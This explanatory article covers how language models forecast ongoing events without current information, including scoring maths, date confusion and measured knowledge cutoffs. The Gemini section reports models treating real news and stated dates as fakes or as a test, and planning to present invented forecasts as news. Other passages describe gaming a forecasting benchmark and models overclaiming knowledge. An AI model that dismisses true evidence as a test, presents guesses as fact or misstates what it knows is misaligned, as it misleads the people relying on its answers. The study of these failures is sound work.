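# How language models forecast ongoing events without current information

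## Forecasting an event already under way

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about the world from text that their developers gathered up to some date. People still ask them to forecast who will win an election, whether a minister will resign by December, or where a share price will be next month. A forecast is a probability for an outcome that the forecaster cannot yet look up. Many of these events are already under way when someone asks. Votes have come in, teams have played or prices have moved, and the model may have seen none of this information.

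One example is the baseball World Series, a best-of-seven final in which the first team to win four games takes the title. On the morning of 28 October 2026, the Milwaukee Brewers led the Tampa Bay Rays by three games to one, according to FanSided's *Can the Tampa Bay Rays overcome a 3-1 World Series deficit?* (2026). Suppose someone asked a model with no internet access that morning who would win. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives June 2026 for a model released in September. Neither model would have the score, or the names of the finalists unless the question included them.

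A baseball fan with a newspaper knows where the series stands and only has to predict whether the Rays will win three games in a row. A language model without current information has to make the same prediction and also work out, or guess, where the series stands.

### Terms

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data supposedly contains nothing. Developers usually announce it, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) sets out the common inference that a model cannot have learned from its training text about events after that date. This inference is slightly too strong. Anthropic defines its "reliable" cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", so a model may know a little about later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) points out that developers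 publish cutoffs to warn users about unreliable answers, not to guarantee that the model contains nothing newer. For a series played in October, the gap of several months should be long enough that this imprecision doesn't matter.

An *ongoing event* is a competition, election, market or other process that has begun or is scheduled, and whose outcome nobody knows yet. Its *current state* is what an informed person would know about it today, such as the score, the list of candidates or the price. A *premise* is any statement about the current state, true or false, that a forecast relies on. Software can supply the current state through *retrieval*, which means searching for documents and adding them to the model's prompt before the model answers. Retrieval is added to the model rather than learned in training. OpenAI, for example, lists web search among the tools that a developer may connect.

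A question *resolves* when its outcome is known and someone can score the forecasts. The usual score is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The Brewers won the series in five games (CBS News, *Milwaukee Brewers beat Tampa Bay Rays in 5 games*, 2026), so a forecaster who had given them an 87.5% chance after the fourth game scored (0.875 − 1)² ≈ 0.016. A forecaster who had said 50% scored (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, and would have scored the same if the Rays had won. The average score over many questions reflects both how well the probabilities match observed frequencies and how well they separate events that happen from events that do not.

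### Two kinds of uncertainty

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as estimating P(Z = 1 | I), where Z is 1 if the question resolves "yes" and I is the information available to the forecaster before the decision. A forecast is therefore always relative to the forecaster's information. The fan and the model are estimating the same Z from different I, so they could give different probabilities even if both reasoned perfectly.

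A language model without current information doesn't know the current state of a best-of-seven series, which might be 3–1, 2–2 or already over. Someone who has read the newspaper knows the score, but both are uncertain about what will happen next, because at 3–1 the trailing team may still win three in a row.

A forecast can concern an event that has already happened if the forecaster doesn't yet know the outcome. Xu and colleagues allow the target of a forecast to be something "future or currently unobserved", and *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing models on replayed questions, accepts outcomes that are settled but not yet public. For example, after a jury reaches its verdict, people outside the jury room can only forecast it until it is read out. A model without search is in the same position for every event since its cutoff, even those that have been widely reported.

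*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes "knowledge gaps" from "forecasting gaps" in models' answers about scientific events. Knowledge gaps dominated for events before the cutoff, but forecasting gaps were often much larger for later events, especially when the models had to predict timing or mechanism. Giving the models more background improved their performance, though substantial forecasting gaps remained. Because that background also dated from before the cutoff, the comparison does not measure how much current information would help a forecaster.

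### A series with an unknown score

Two equal teams, A and B, are playing a best-of-seven series in which each game is an independent coin toss. The dates of the first four games have passed. A model has this information but no results, and someone asks it for the probability that A wins the series.

Four games can go sixteen equally likely ways. One of them gives A a 4–0 sweep, four give A a 3–1 lead, six leave the teams level at 2–2, four put A 1–3 behind, and one gives B the sweep. A's chance of winning the series from these scores is 1, 7/8, 1/2, 1/8 and 0. (At 3–1 team B must win three in a row, and ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8.)

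*Averaging over the scores.* The model can weight each of these chances by the probability of its score:

(1 × 1 + 4 × 7/8 + 6 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/8 + 1 × 0) / 16 = 1/2

It answers 50%, and its Brier score will be 0.25 whoever wins.

A forecaster who knows the series score and states the true chance p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), since the penalty is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p. The expected Brier score is 7/64, or 0.109, at 3–1 either way, 0.25 at 2–2, and zero after a sweep. Weighting these values by how often each series score occurs gives an average of 8/16 × 0.109 + 6/16 × 0.25 = 0.148.

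Now suppose the model invents a score, picking one at random according to the true probabilities, and forecasts as though it were real. Half the time it imagines that one team leads 3–1 and gives that team an 87.5% chance of winning the series. The real series has no connection with the imagined one, so the favoured team wins only half the time, and the expected penalty is ½ × 0.016 + ½ × 0.766 = 0.391. An imagined sweep is worse, because it leads to a forecast of 0% or 100% that is wrong half the time, for an expected penalty of 0.5. An imagined 2–2 score leads to a 50% forecast and the usual penalty of 0.25. The overall expected penalty is 8/16 × 0.391 + 2/16 × 0.5 + 6/16 × 0.25 = 0.352.

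The inventing model's arithmetic is correct, since a team that leads 3–1 should get 87.5%. The whole loss comes from the premise, so a reader who checked only the step from premise to probability would find no error. In the 2026 World Series, a model that happened to imagine the Rays ahead 3–1 would have given the Brewers 12.5% and scored 0.766.

Real teams are not equal. FanSided described the Brewers as the best team in the league, and if that was right, 87.5% was probably too low for them. The same article lists nine teams that came back from 3–1 down in a World Series to reach a deciding game, six of which won it. That list can't be used to check the 1/8 figure because it leaves out every team that fell 3–1 behind and lost before a deciding game.

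### The value of knowing the current state

The three results, 0.148, 0.250 and 0.352, are evenly spaced, about 0.102 apart. The even spacing is not specific to baseball. Let p be the chance of the outcome given the current state, so that p varies between states. Let m be the average of p over the states, weighted by their probabilities, and let V be the variance of p, the average squared distance of p from m.

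A forecaster who averages over the states says m and expects a score of m(1 − m).

A forecaster who knows the state gives the probability p, so their expected score is the average of p(1 − p), which equals m minus the average of p². Since the average of p² is m² + V, the expected score is **m(1 − m) − V**.

A forecaster who invents a state gives a forecast q that has the same mean m and variance V as p but is independent of the outcome Y. The error q − Y is the sum of q − m and m − Y. The first part has an expected square of V, and the second has an expected square of m(1 − m). The cross term averages to zero because q and Y are independent, so the expected score is **m(1 − m) + V**.

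So the gain from knowing the current state equals the variance of the outcome's probability across states, and a forecaster who invents a state loses exactly as much. Both the gain and the loss are close to zero when every possible state would lead to nearly the same forecast, and they grow as the forecasts differ more.

The second half of the rule generously assumes that a language model invents states in their true proportions. If a model always relies on the same premise, and so always states the same probability f, its loss is (f − m)² instead. In the series, always assuming a 2–2 tie gives no loss because it leads to 50% anyway, but always assuming that A leads 3–1 gives a loss of 0.141, which is more than random invention gives.

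Economists have proved more general versions of the first half. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) shows that the expected reduction in uncertainty equals the expected value of the news that causes it, provided that both measures come from the same decision problem. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that when a person revises beliefs correctly over time, the expected sum of the squared changes in those beliefs equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The value of the score after four games is therefore the sum of four smaller values, one for each game the model missed. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) defines suspense as the variance of the next period's beliefs, so the value of the score is also the total suspense of those four games.

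It is larger in late games. The next table shows the same calculation for each stage of the series. A forecaster who averages over the scores expects 0.25 at every stage.

| Game dates passed | Expected score, knowing the result so far | Expected score, inventing a result | Gain from knowing | Gain if the series is certainly still going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.274 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
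| 2 | 0.201 | 0.299 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.176 | 0.324 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 0.148 | 0.352 | 0.102 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.117 | 0.383 | 0.133 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.078 | 0.422 | 0.172 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | – |

Knowing the score helps little after one game, since a 1–0 lead only raises the leading team's chance of winning the series from 50% to 66%. By the seventh date, a forecaster who has followed the score knows who won, while a model that invents the score names a winner at random and is wrong half the time.

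The last column differs because someone who asks "who will win?" normally implies that the series is not over, and a model can use that. After four games, this rules out a sweep. After six, the only possible score is 3–3, so the model can deduce it without seeing any results, and reading a newspaper would add nothing. The gain from current information is therefore largest around the middle of an unfinished series. How much information a model lacks depends on the question, which often contains a good deal of the current state.

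A live experiment on football supports this. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kickoff, both with and without web search. They scored the forecasts over three outcomes (a win for either side or a draw) using a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better and giving all three outcomes equal probability scores 0.667. A day before the match, the models averaged 0.535 without search and 0.512 with it. Search therefore lowered the score by 0.023 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.040), or about 4%, whereas knowing the result of four games in the coin-toss series lowers it by 41%.

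The design of Schröder and colleagues' experiment helps explain the gap. The prompts named the two teams, the stage of the tournament, the kickoff time and the venue if known, and no match had started. Search could add recent form, injuries, line-ups and betting odds, which shift the probabilities of a single match by modest amounts, so V was probably small. Later news also changed little, as forecasts with search improved by only 0.002 between a day before kickoff and two hours before. In addition, the rule gives the gain for a forecaster who finds the current state and uses it correctly, whereas the models were imperfect forecasters and searched in only 84.5% of the cases in which they could.

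When many questions depend on the same state, inventing that state also tends to make the answers right or wrong together. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who must answer questions about American politics in 2025 and considers the presidential election a toss-up. The forecaster could pick one winner and base every answer on that guess. Suppose each question has a 90% chance of "yes" under one winner and 10% under the other. If the guess is right, the average Brier score is 0.09, the same as for someone who knew the winner. If it is wrong, the average is 0.73. The expected score is 0.41, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time, as the rule predicts with V = 0.16. But half the time the guess is right, and the forecaster scores much better than one who answered 50%. Paleka and colleagues describe this as a way to top a benchmark deliberately. A model that assumes a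 winner without saying so makes the same bet unintentionally, and a single election cannot show whether a good score came from knowledge or luck.

### Old polls and old prices

Most ongoing events are less clear-cut than the score in a series. In an election, a model is likely to have an opinion poll from before its cutoff, which is evidence about where the race stands today. The model should again average, by forecasting from each position the race may have moved to since the poll and weighting the results by how likely each position is. This pulls a leader's chances towards 50%, because the forecast has to cover movement since the poll as well as movement still to come.

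Suppose a candidate led by four points in an old poll, and the final margin differs from today's lead by a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of four points. The race has also drifted since the poll by an independent amount of the same size. A model that treats the old poll as current gives the candidate an 84% chance of winning, while one that allows for drift gives 76%. Compared with the 76% forecast, treating the old poll as current worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.007, whereas having a fresh poll would improve it by about 0.056. Stale data near the centre of the possible current states does far less harm than a random draw from those states, but only if the race itself is still the same. Allowing for drift doesn't help if the candidate has withdrawn.

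Unlike a poll, a market price is already a probability, or close to one. If traders priced the event sensibly, the old price was their average over everything that might happen next, including what has happened since. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, states the principle that a present credence is the expected value of a future credence. A model that has only the old price should therefore repeat it as its forecast, without adding drift or inventing news, but should not present it as today's price. The value of seeing today's price is the variance of the price change since then.

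Lewis adds that the change need not be symmetrical, and that it is typically lopsided for questions that ask whether something will happen by a given date. Suppose a market in January gave a minister a 40% chance of resigning before the end of the year, with the same risk in each month the minister remained in office. By July, there is a 23% chance that the minister has already resigned, in which case the price is 100%. Otherwise, the price has fallen to 23%, because half the time has passed without a resignation. The average over both cases is still 40%, and knowing which one holds is worth 0.105, about as much as knowing the score after four games of the series. A model that cannot tell whether the minister is still in office should stay at 40%. If the wording of the question shows that the minister is still in office, the right answer is 23%, even if the model has read no news since January.

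## How a model settles on what today's date is

The 23% chance that the minister resigns is right only in July. By the start of December, the same reasoning gives about 4%, so a forecaster needs the date as well as the news. A language model has no clock, but it can take the date from its prompt. If the prompt doesn't include one, the model guesses the date based on its training.

Language models are trained in at least two stages. In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, which produces a *base model*. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to imitate example responses to requests, which makes it usable as an assistant. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) that a model picks up one version of the current year in pre-training and another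 in fine-tuning.

### The year implied by verb tense

Base models answer direct questions poorly, so van Adrichem and colleagues inferred each model's current year from the verb tenses it predicted. They prompted models with "In [year] there", using years from 1950 to 2050, and recorded the probabilities of the next word. "Was" and "were" imply that the year is over, while "is", "are" and "will" imply that it is current or in the future. The *associative current year* is the first year for which the past-tense words are less likely than the others.

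Across 13 base models, the year a model treated as current differed from the end of its pre-training data by about ten months on average. The year was too early for eight models, correct for four and too late for one.

Language models are out of step with the present, probably because people keep writing about a year long after it ends. Training text that stops in December 2023 includes eight years of retrospective writing about 2015 but almost none about 2023. The last year or two before the data ends therefore appear mostly in the present or future tense, as the current year would. *Set the Clock* (2024) also cites research that attributes the problem partly to chaotic training corpora.

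Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the link to the training text by counting the verb tenses that followed "In [year] there" in samples of it. They used OLMo 2, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI trained first on a large web corpus and then on a smaller, curated one. The counts implied a current year of 2020 for the first corpus and 2024 for the second. Between the two training stages, the smaller model's associative year moved from 2021 to 2023, and the larger model's from 2022 to 2024.

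The researchers found a single direction in the larger model's internal activity that carried this distinction. When they copied its value from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the predicted tense changed to match the first prompt. Copying the value of a random direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, all of which required no change of tense. The model retrieves a tense from a year much as it retrieves a fact about something from its name.

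The models' knowledge of events gave a much worse estimate of the year. The data for OLMo 2 ends in 2023, yet the models mostly used the past tense after "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to games held in 2026. The researchers also asked for the latest holder of 18 recurring titles, such as host of the Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current in 2023 for only 4% of prompts, and a real but older answer for 81%. A model can therefore use verb tenses as if the year were 2023 but give facts that were current several years earlier.

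### The year a model states

The *declarative current year* is the year a model gives when asked directly, averaged over ten differently worded prompts. Before fine-tuning, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning, every answer was 2023, and the average probability the model assigned to its answer rose from 6% to 60%.

Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with altered data to find out what it had contributed. They first removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left no years. The model still learned to answer consistently, but it gave the year as 2021. They then added a constant to every four-digit number, and the stated year moved by about the same amount. Adding 200, for instance, made the model give the year as 2223. Instruction tuning therefore makes the answer consistent, and the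 dates in the examples largely determine which year the model gives.

The researchers also switched off parts of the larger model to see which ones affected the stated year. Different parts mattered depending on how the question was worded, so the researchers found no equivalent of the single direction that controls tense. This difference is hard to notice in ordinary use because, after fine-tuning, both years fall within a year of the end of the training data, but they diverge when someone tries to change the date.

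### Putting the date in the prompt

The easiest way to update a model on the date is to state it in the *system prompt*, the instructions that come before the user's message. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried the line "The current year is [year]" with every year from 1900 to 2250. They had fine-tuned a version of the smaller OLMo 2 model with a line of this kind. In that version, the declarative year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases and the associative year in 1.7%. Without this fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

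The 1.7% needs careful interpretation because the associative year always fell between 2019 and 2030. At most 12 of the 351 target years could have matched, and about six did. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, the associative year was also 2029, but when the prompt gave 2041, it was 2024. A deployed model usually needs a correction of only a year or two, which is a much easier test.

All the models in the study were open and fairly small. OLMo 2's smaller model has one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the largest models tested have 27 billion. The researchers repeated the prompting test on other models, including Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with mixed results:

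| Model | Declarative year matches the prompt | Associative year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 100% | 53.3% |

The largest Qwen model shifted its associative year far more often than the smaller ones, so the rigidity may weaken with size, though the Gemma models did not improve with size. Editing the weights of the smaller OLMo 2 model brought its associative year within six years of each of the eight target years, but its declarative year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

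It is also unclear how much the associative year affects anything besides grammar. A model that writes "in 2026 there will be" after reading that it is 2027 has used the wrong tense, but van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether its forecasts are also wrong.

### Gemini and the year 2025

Google's Gemini models have gotten the date itself wrong, not just verb tenses. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a complaint by the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Google's Nano Banana model about events in December 2024. It replied that December 2024 was in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025. In April 2025, a user reported in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that the model's reasoning had attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty system clock.

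The best-known episode came in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Gemini 3 and the model would not accept that the year was 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Karpathy's account in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* (2025). When Karpathy showed the model articles and images as proof, it called them AI-generated fakes and pointed to supposed "dead giveaways". Karpathy later noticed that the search tool was off. With search on, the model found the date and conceded. Karpathy suspected that this early version had an out-of-date system prompt. If so, the prompt may have supported the wrong year.

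In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025), Alice Blair describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent AI news. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but the model's reasoning treated that date as the future and the newsletter as fiction. It also treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, as invented. The edits showed no sign of this reasoning.

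Search results did not always lead a model to the correct date. Jeff Kaufman's *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (February 2026) quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning on questions about current affairs. In one example, the model treated news pages that mentioned the sitting vice-president as possible "alternate reality or satire". In a second, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it. A reply in the Google forum thread *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)* (2026) recommends stating the date in the prompt, but in Kaufman's second example the model treated the stated date as further evidence of a test.

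Kaufman adds that the model "nearly always" reached a reasonable answer in the end. These are also single conversations, chosen because they were strange, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

### Tracing the disbelief to training data

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) describes a more systematic test (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). Researchers used 800 prompts to ask models to summarise documents dated 2026. They defined *date confusion* as any doubt, in the reasoning or the answer, that the year really was 2026, and used another model to flag responses that showed it.

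To find the cause, the team fine-tuned several copies of the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts, varying only the example responses. Date confusion persisted in the copy trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not in those trained on responses from other developers' models. Since all the copies had the same pre-training, old text alone cannot explain the confusion. Pre-training may lead a model to assume too early a date, but whether it disputes the date of a document from 2026 seems to depend largely on the responses used to fine-tune it.

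In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two responses being compared, Gemini's or the alternative, mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for those prompts alone was enough to produce the confusion about the date, and replacing them with another model's responses removed it. Deleting the prompts altogether had almost no effect. Google DeepMind interprets this to mean that doubting the date fits the rest of Gemini's manner closely enough to return even without direct examples. If so, removing bad examples is not enough, and a model needs examples that treat a recent date as ordinary.

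Blair had guessed that the habit came from too much *reinforcement learning* on test-like tasks. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards successful answers, and DeepMind's experiment shows that fine-tuning can pass the habit on without it. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) also reports that Gemini models behaved much the same on most safety tests before and after reinforcement learning. But the example responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was itself a finished model, so the experiment does not explain how the habit first arose.

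DeepMind's test predates Gemini 4 and covered Gemini models only up to 3.1 Pro, so it doesn't show whether the newest models still doubt the date. Other models may have the same problem. A reader who commented on DeepMind's post ran a quick check on two of Google's open Gemma models and on Qwen3.5, and found that the Gemma models disbelieved dates, but not much more than Qwen did.

### What a wrong date does to a forecast

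None of these tests scored forecasts, so the effect of a wrong date can only be illustrated with worked examples. The effect is clearest on questions with a deadline, such as whether a minister will resign by the end of the year. If the chance of resignation is 4.2% each month and the minister is still in office on 1 December, the right probability is 4.2%. A model that takes the date to be 1 January counts twelve months of risk instead of one and answers 40%, which worsens its expected Brier score from 0.040 to 0.168.

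In an election, the same mistake pulls the forecast towards 50%. Suppose a candidate leads by four points a month before the vote and has an 84% chance of winning, and the uncertainty about the final margin grows with the square root of the time left. A model that treats the vote as twelve months away would give the candidate a 61% chance. A question about "the next 30 days" avoids the problem, because the model doesn't have to work out how much time is left.

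A model with a wrong date may also treat past events as future ones. When Kaufman asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini's reasoning included a plan to write a "future forecast" and present it as news. A forecaster who makes this mistake on a settled question might give 70% to something that has already happened and score 0.09, where a reader of the news would score zero. In the coin-toss series, however, the mistake adds no further loss, because a model that treats the first game as still to come answers 50%, the same answer it would get by averaging over the possible scores.

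Finally, a model may doubt news that is true. Suppose it gives probability *w* to a report being real, and would otherwise use *m*, its forecast without the report. Its forecast then moves only a fraction *w* of the way from *m* to the informed probability *p*. This leaves an error of (1 − *w*)(*p* − *m*), which adds (1 − *w*)²*V* to the expected Brier score, where *V* is again the value of knowing the current state. The model loses only a quarter of that value at *w* = ½, but all of it at *w* = 0, where searching doesn't improve the forecast. For example, if told that the Brewers lead 3–1, a model with *w* = ½ would give them 69%, while a reader who trusted the report would give them 87.5%.

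Moderate doubt does fairly little harm by this measure, but it is hard to detect. When Gemini names the right office-holder after pages of suspicion, the suspicion has not harmed the answer. A probability of 69% could come from sound reasoning about a close contest or from half-believing the score, and someone who sees only the number cannot tell which.

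## Where a model's knowledge ends and what it says about that

A forecaster with only an old poll must allow for movement since then, which requires knowing today's date and the date of the forecaster's last information. A language model can get the second date wrong as easily as the first. Developers state a knowledge cutoff, but the *effective cutoff*, the date when a model's knowledge ends according to tests, is often earlier. The model's own account of when its knowledge ends may match neither cutoff.

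### Why knowledge fades before the cutoff

Training text contains little about the last few months it covers, which affects a model's facts as well as the verb tenses that van Adrichem and colleagues studied. Different stages of training can also use data of different ages. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, a "reliable" cutoff of February 2025 and a training data cutoff of July 2025. According to the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, the public web text stopped in February, and the training mix also included private data from third parties and material from labelling services. Those other sources presumably account for the five extra months. If so, the model has scattered facts from the spring of 2025 but no broad coverage of it.

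Anthropic gives June 2026 as both dates for Claude Fable 5.1, and its *Models overview* lists the same month for all four current Claude models. The last few months before June are still thinly covered, even though the two dates match.

### Measuring the cutoff with dated documents

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the distinction between stated and effective cutoffs. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured the *perplexity* of each version, a score for how improbable a text is under the model. Perplexity is lower for text that resembles the training data, so the month whose versions have the lowest average perplexity is taken as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

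Models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, best fitted Wikipedia pages from March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. The RedPajama models best fitted pages from mid-2019, even though their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for the reason and found that over 80% of RedPajama's Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Web crawls pick up old copies of pages, so even a crawl from 2023 contains Wikipedia text from 2016. Developers' duplicate filters missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers, so many old versions of a page outweighed the single new one. The Pile avoided this because its makers had included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested models trained on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp low point disappeared and the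 effective cutoff moved earlier.

The result was different for news articles, which nobody rewrites each month. Perplexity on *New York Times* articles began to rise in early 2020, when the Pile's data ended. A model can thus have a later cutoff for news than for pages that editors keep revising. Much of the current information about ongoing events, such as league tables and lists of candidates, appears on revised pages, and the training data mixes old versions of these with the latest one.

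The method needs the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also finds the version of a page that best matches those probabilities, not the last fact the model can recall.

### Measuring the cutoff with questions about the news

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tests where a model's knowledge ends by asking it about recent events, a method that works for any model that can answer questions. The researchers selected 1,713 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, about seven a week, using only those whose answers were hard to predict before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model scored the answers from 0 (wrong) to 2 (fully right), and an algorithm searched the scores, in date order, for sudden drops.

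The main drop in Grok-4's score came in November 2024, which matches the cutoff stated by its developer, xAI. When the model was asked for its cutoff, its answer was about a year too early. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B has a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, and its own answer was September 2021.

A gap like GPT-OSS's matters to a forecaster who treats a lack of news about an event as evidence that it didn't happen. Someone forecasting whether the minister with a 40% chance of resigning within a year is still in office may trust the stated cutoff and assume that the model's knowledge would include any resignation before July 2024. If its knowledge of politics really ends ten months earlier, there is a 35% chance that it is missing a resignation from those ten months.

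Some models' knowledge declines in steps. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 for questions about events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developer first trained it on text up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of newer material. That may be right, but eleven of the 35 models tested have their first drop between 19 and 26 February 2023, and those eleven come from nine companies, which are unlikely to have all ended a training stage in the same week. A shared source of web text or a change in the questions could also explain the shared timing.

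### FinDendro: comparing knowledge with claims

These measurements would be less necessary if a model could report the limits of its knowledge. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this, using FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026. The facts cover monthly economic figures, month-end share prices of 50 large companies and interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

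Each fact appears in three tasks. In the *value task*, the model chooses the correct value from four options, for example 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8% for US inflation in June 2023. In the *claim task*, each value appears twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once with an admission that it is guessing. The model has to recall the value in one version of this task and predict it in another. The *dated prediction* is the prediction version preceded by an instruction to assume that today is the last day of the month before the one in question, here 31 May 2023.

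A model can often pick the right value without knowing it, so Qian and colleagues added two controls. When measuring knowledge, they left out the 47% of numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. This left 1,007 numerical facts and all 333 interest-rate decisions, or 1,340 *controlled* facts. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so they averaged accuracy over rises, cuts and no change. A model that always answers "unchanged" then scores only one third on the rate decisions. Random guessing on the controlled facts scores (1,007 × ¼ + 333 × ⅓) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27.

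The end of a model's knowledge is defined as the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its own 2015–2020 accuracy. The end of its claims to knowledge is defined as the last quarter in which it made such claims at least half as often as in 2015–2020.

| Model | Correct on controlled facts | Claims to know (all facts) | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it denies knowing | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Stated cutoff |
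|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | Sept 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | Dec 2023 |

GPT-5 knew much more than it claimed to know. Its 76% accuracy includes lucky guesses. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about (0.76 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 67% of the controlled facts. The 38% it claimed to know is a share of the full set of facts, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. For a fairer comparison, on controlled facts from before its knowledge ended, GPT-5 claimed to know 54% and answered 75% of the rest correctly.

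Some of those denials may be reasonable. GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the correct $55.51. A model that remembers only that Intel traded in the mid-fifties doesn't know the price to the cent, but can still choose well among four options. The results by type of fact fit this explanation. On share prices, GPT-5 was right 59% of the time but claimed to know the answer 5% of the time. On interest-rate decisions, which have only three possible answers, all four models claimed to know the answer about as often as they were right.

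When a model forecasts an ongoing event, wrongly claiming knowledge does more harm than wrongly denying it. GPT-5 denied knowledge of essentially every fact from after its knowledge ended. Llama's accuracy fell to about chance on facts from after mid-2021, two and a half years before its stated cutoff, but it claimed to know 22% of the later controlled facts. Two smaller Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of all facts but got only 36–37% of the controlled ones right.

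Asking models to answer as if predicting from a past date changed how often they claimed to know the answer far more than it changed their accuracy. GPT-5's claims of knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. DeepSeek's claims rose from 37% to 46%, with almost no change in accuracy. The instruction therefore doesn't stop a model from using what it learned about later events. For facts from before its knowledge ended, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its dated answers as predictions, and 82% of those were right. For later facts, its accuracy was 39%.

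Qian and colleagues also tested models trained only on text from before a fixed year. Such models should be unable to leak later outcomes, but these were so small that they scored near chance on events both before and after their cutoffs.

### Why the tests disagree

The three question-based tests of Meta's Llama models disagree about when the models' knowledge ends. FinDendro puts the end of Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge in mid-2021, while LLMLagBench finds drops in February and September 2023. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B's recall ended in December 2023, the cutoff Meta states. The difference in model version is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since LLMLagBench found drops in the same two months for Llama 3.1 and 3.3.

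The kind of question probably matters more. FinDendro asks for exact figures and sets the cutoff where the model has lost half of its advantage over chance. Jia asks only for the direction of an outcome, sampled 20 times, and sets the cutoff at the last month in which a recall score stays above 0.1. Jia's test is more lenient, so it places the cutoff at the end of the period in which the model's knowledge fades, while FinDendro's places it at the start. Even with the lenient test, Jia's measured cutoffs fell up to eight months before the stated ones across 15 models from seven companies.

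A single effective cutoff is too simple for forecasting, because a model may correctly identify which party was ahead in a given month but not by how much. Anyone who wants to find out how out of date a model's information about an event is should test it on dated facts of the same kind.

### Admitting ignorance

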